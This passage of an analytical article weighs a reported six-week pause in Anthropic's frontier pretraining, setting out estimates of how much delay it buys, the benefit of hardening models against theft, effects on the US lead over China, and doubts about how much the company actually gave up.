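In the model, six weeks without pretraining cause a delay of only two or three days because almost everything else continues. Researchers can still run experiments, improve algorithms and give existing models further training, and pretraining can use what they have learned when it starts in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The group has a reason to favor a small estimate because it wants a much longer slowdown, and the estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI speeds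 up research. Still, the true delay would have to be many times longer to make much difference to a two-to-three-year forecast.

Delay was only one of the purposes. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal, it could keep attackers from getting a copy without safeguards for far more than three extra days. Lifland's figure doesn't include that benefit, which nobody outside the company can measure yet.

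The recurring wait is useful under deep uncertainty because it slows progress most if AI is speeding up research a great deal, which is also when a slowdown is most valuable. The AI Futures Project made this point about a similar rule with a nine-month wait. If AI contributes little to research, companies lose little by waiting, so people who disagree completely about self-improving AI could support the same rule.

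The wait may be too short. Gould and Bostock recall that in September Amodei argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. They estimate that the 60-day wait would provide about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day version inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

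These estimates leave out how longer waits could shrink the US lead over China. If US companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei says, a four-month delay could use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. The loss may be smaller, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Slowing the leading American developers reduces the risk of misuse only if the makers of open-weight models slow down too.

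It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, WPXI reports, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security by January isn't satisfactory, but Anthropic alone will decide what counts as satisfactory.
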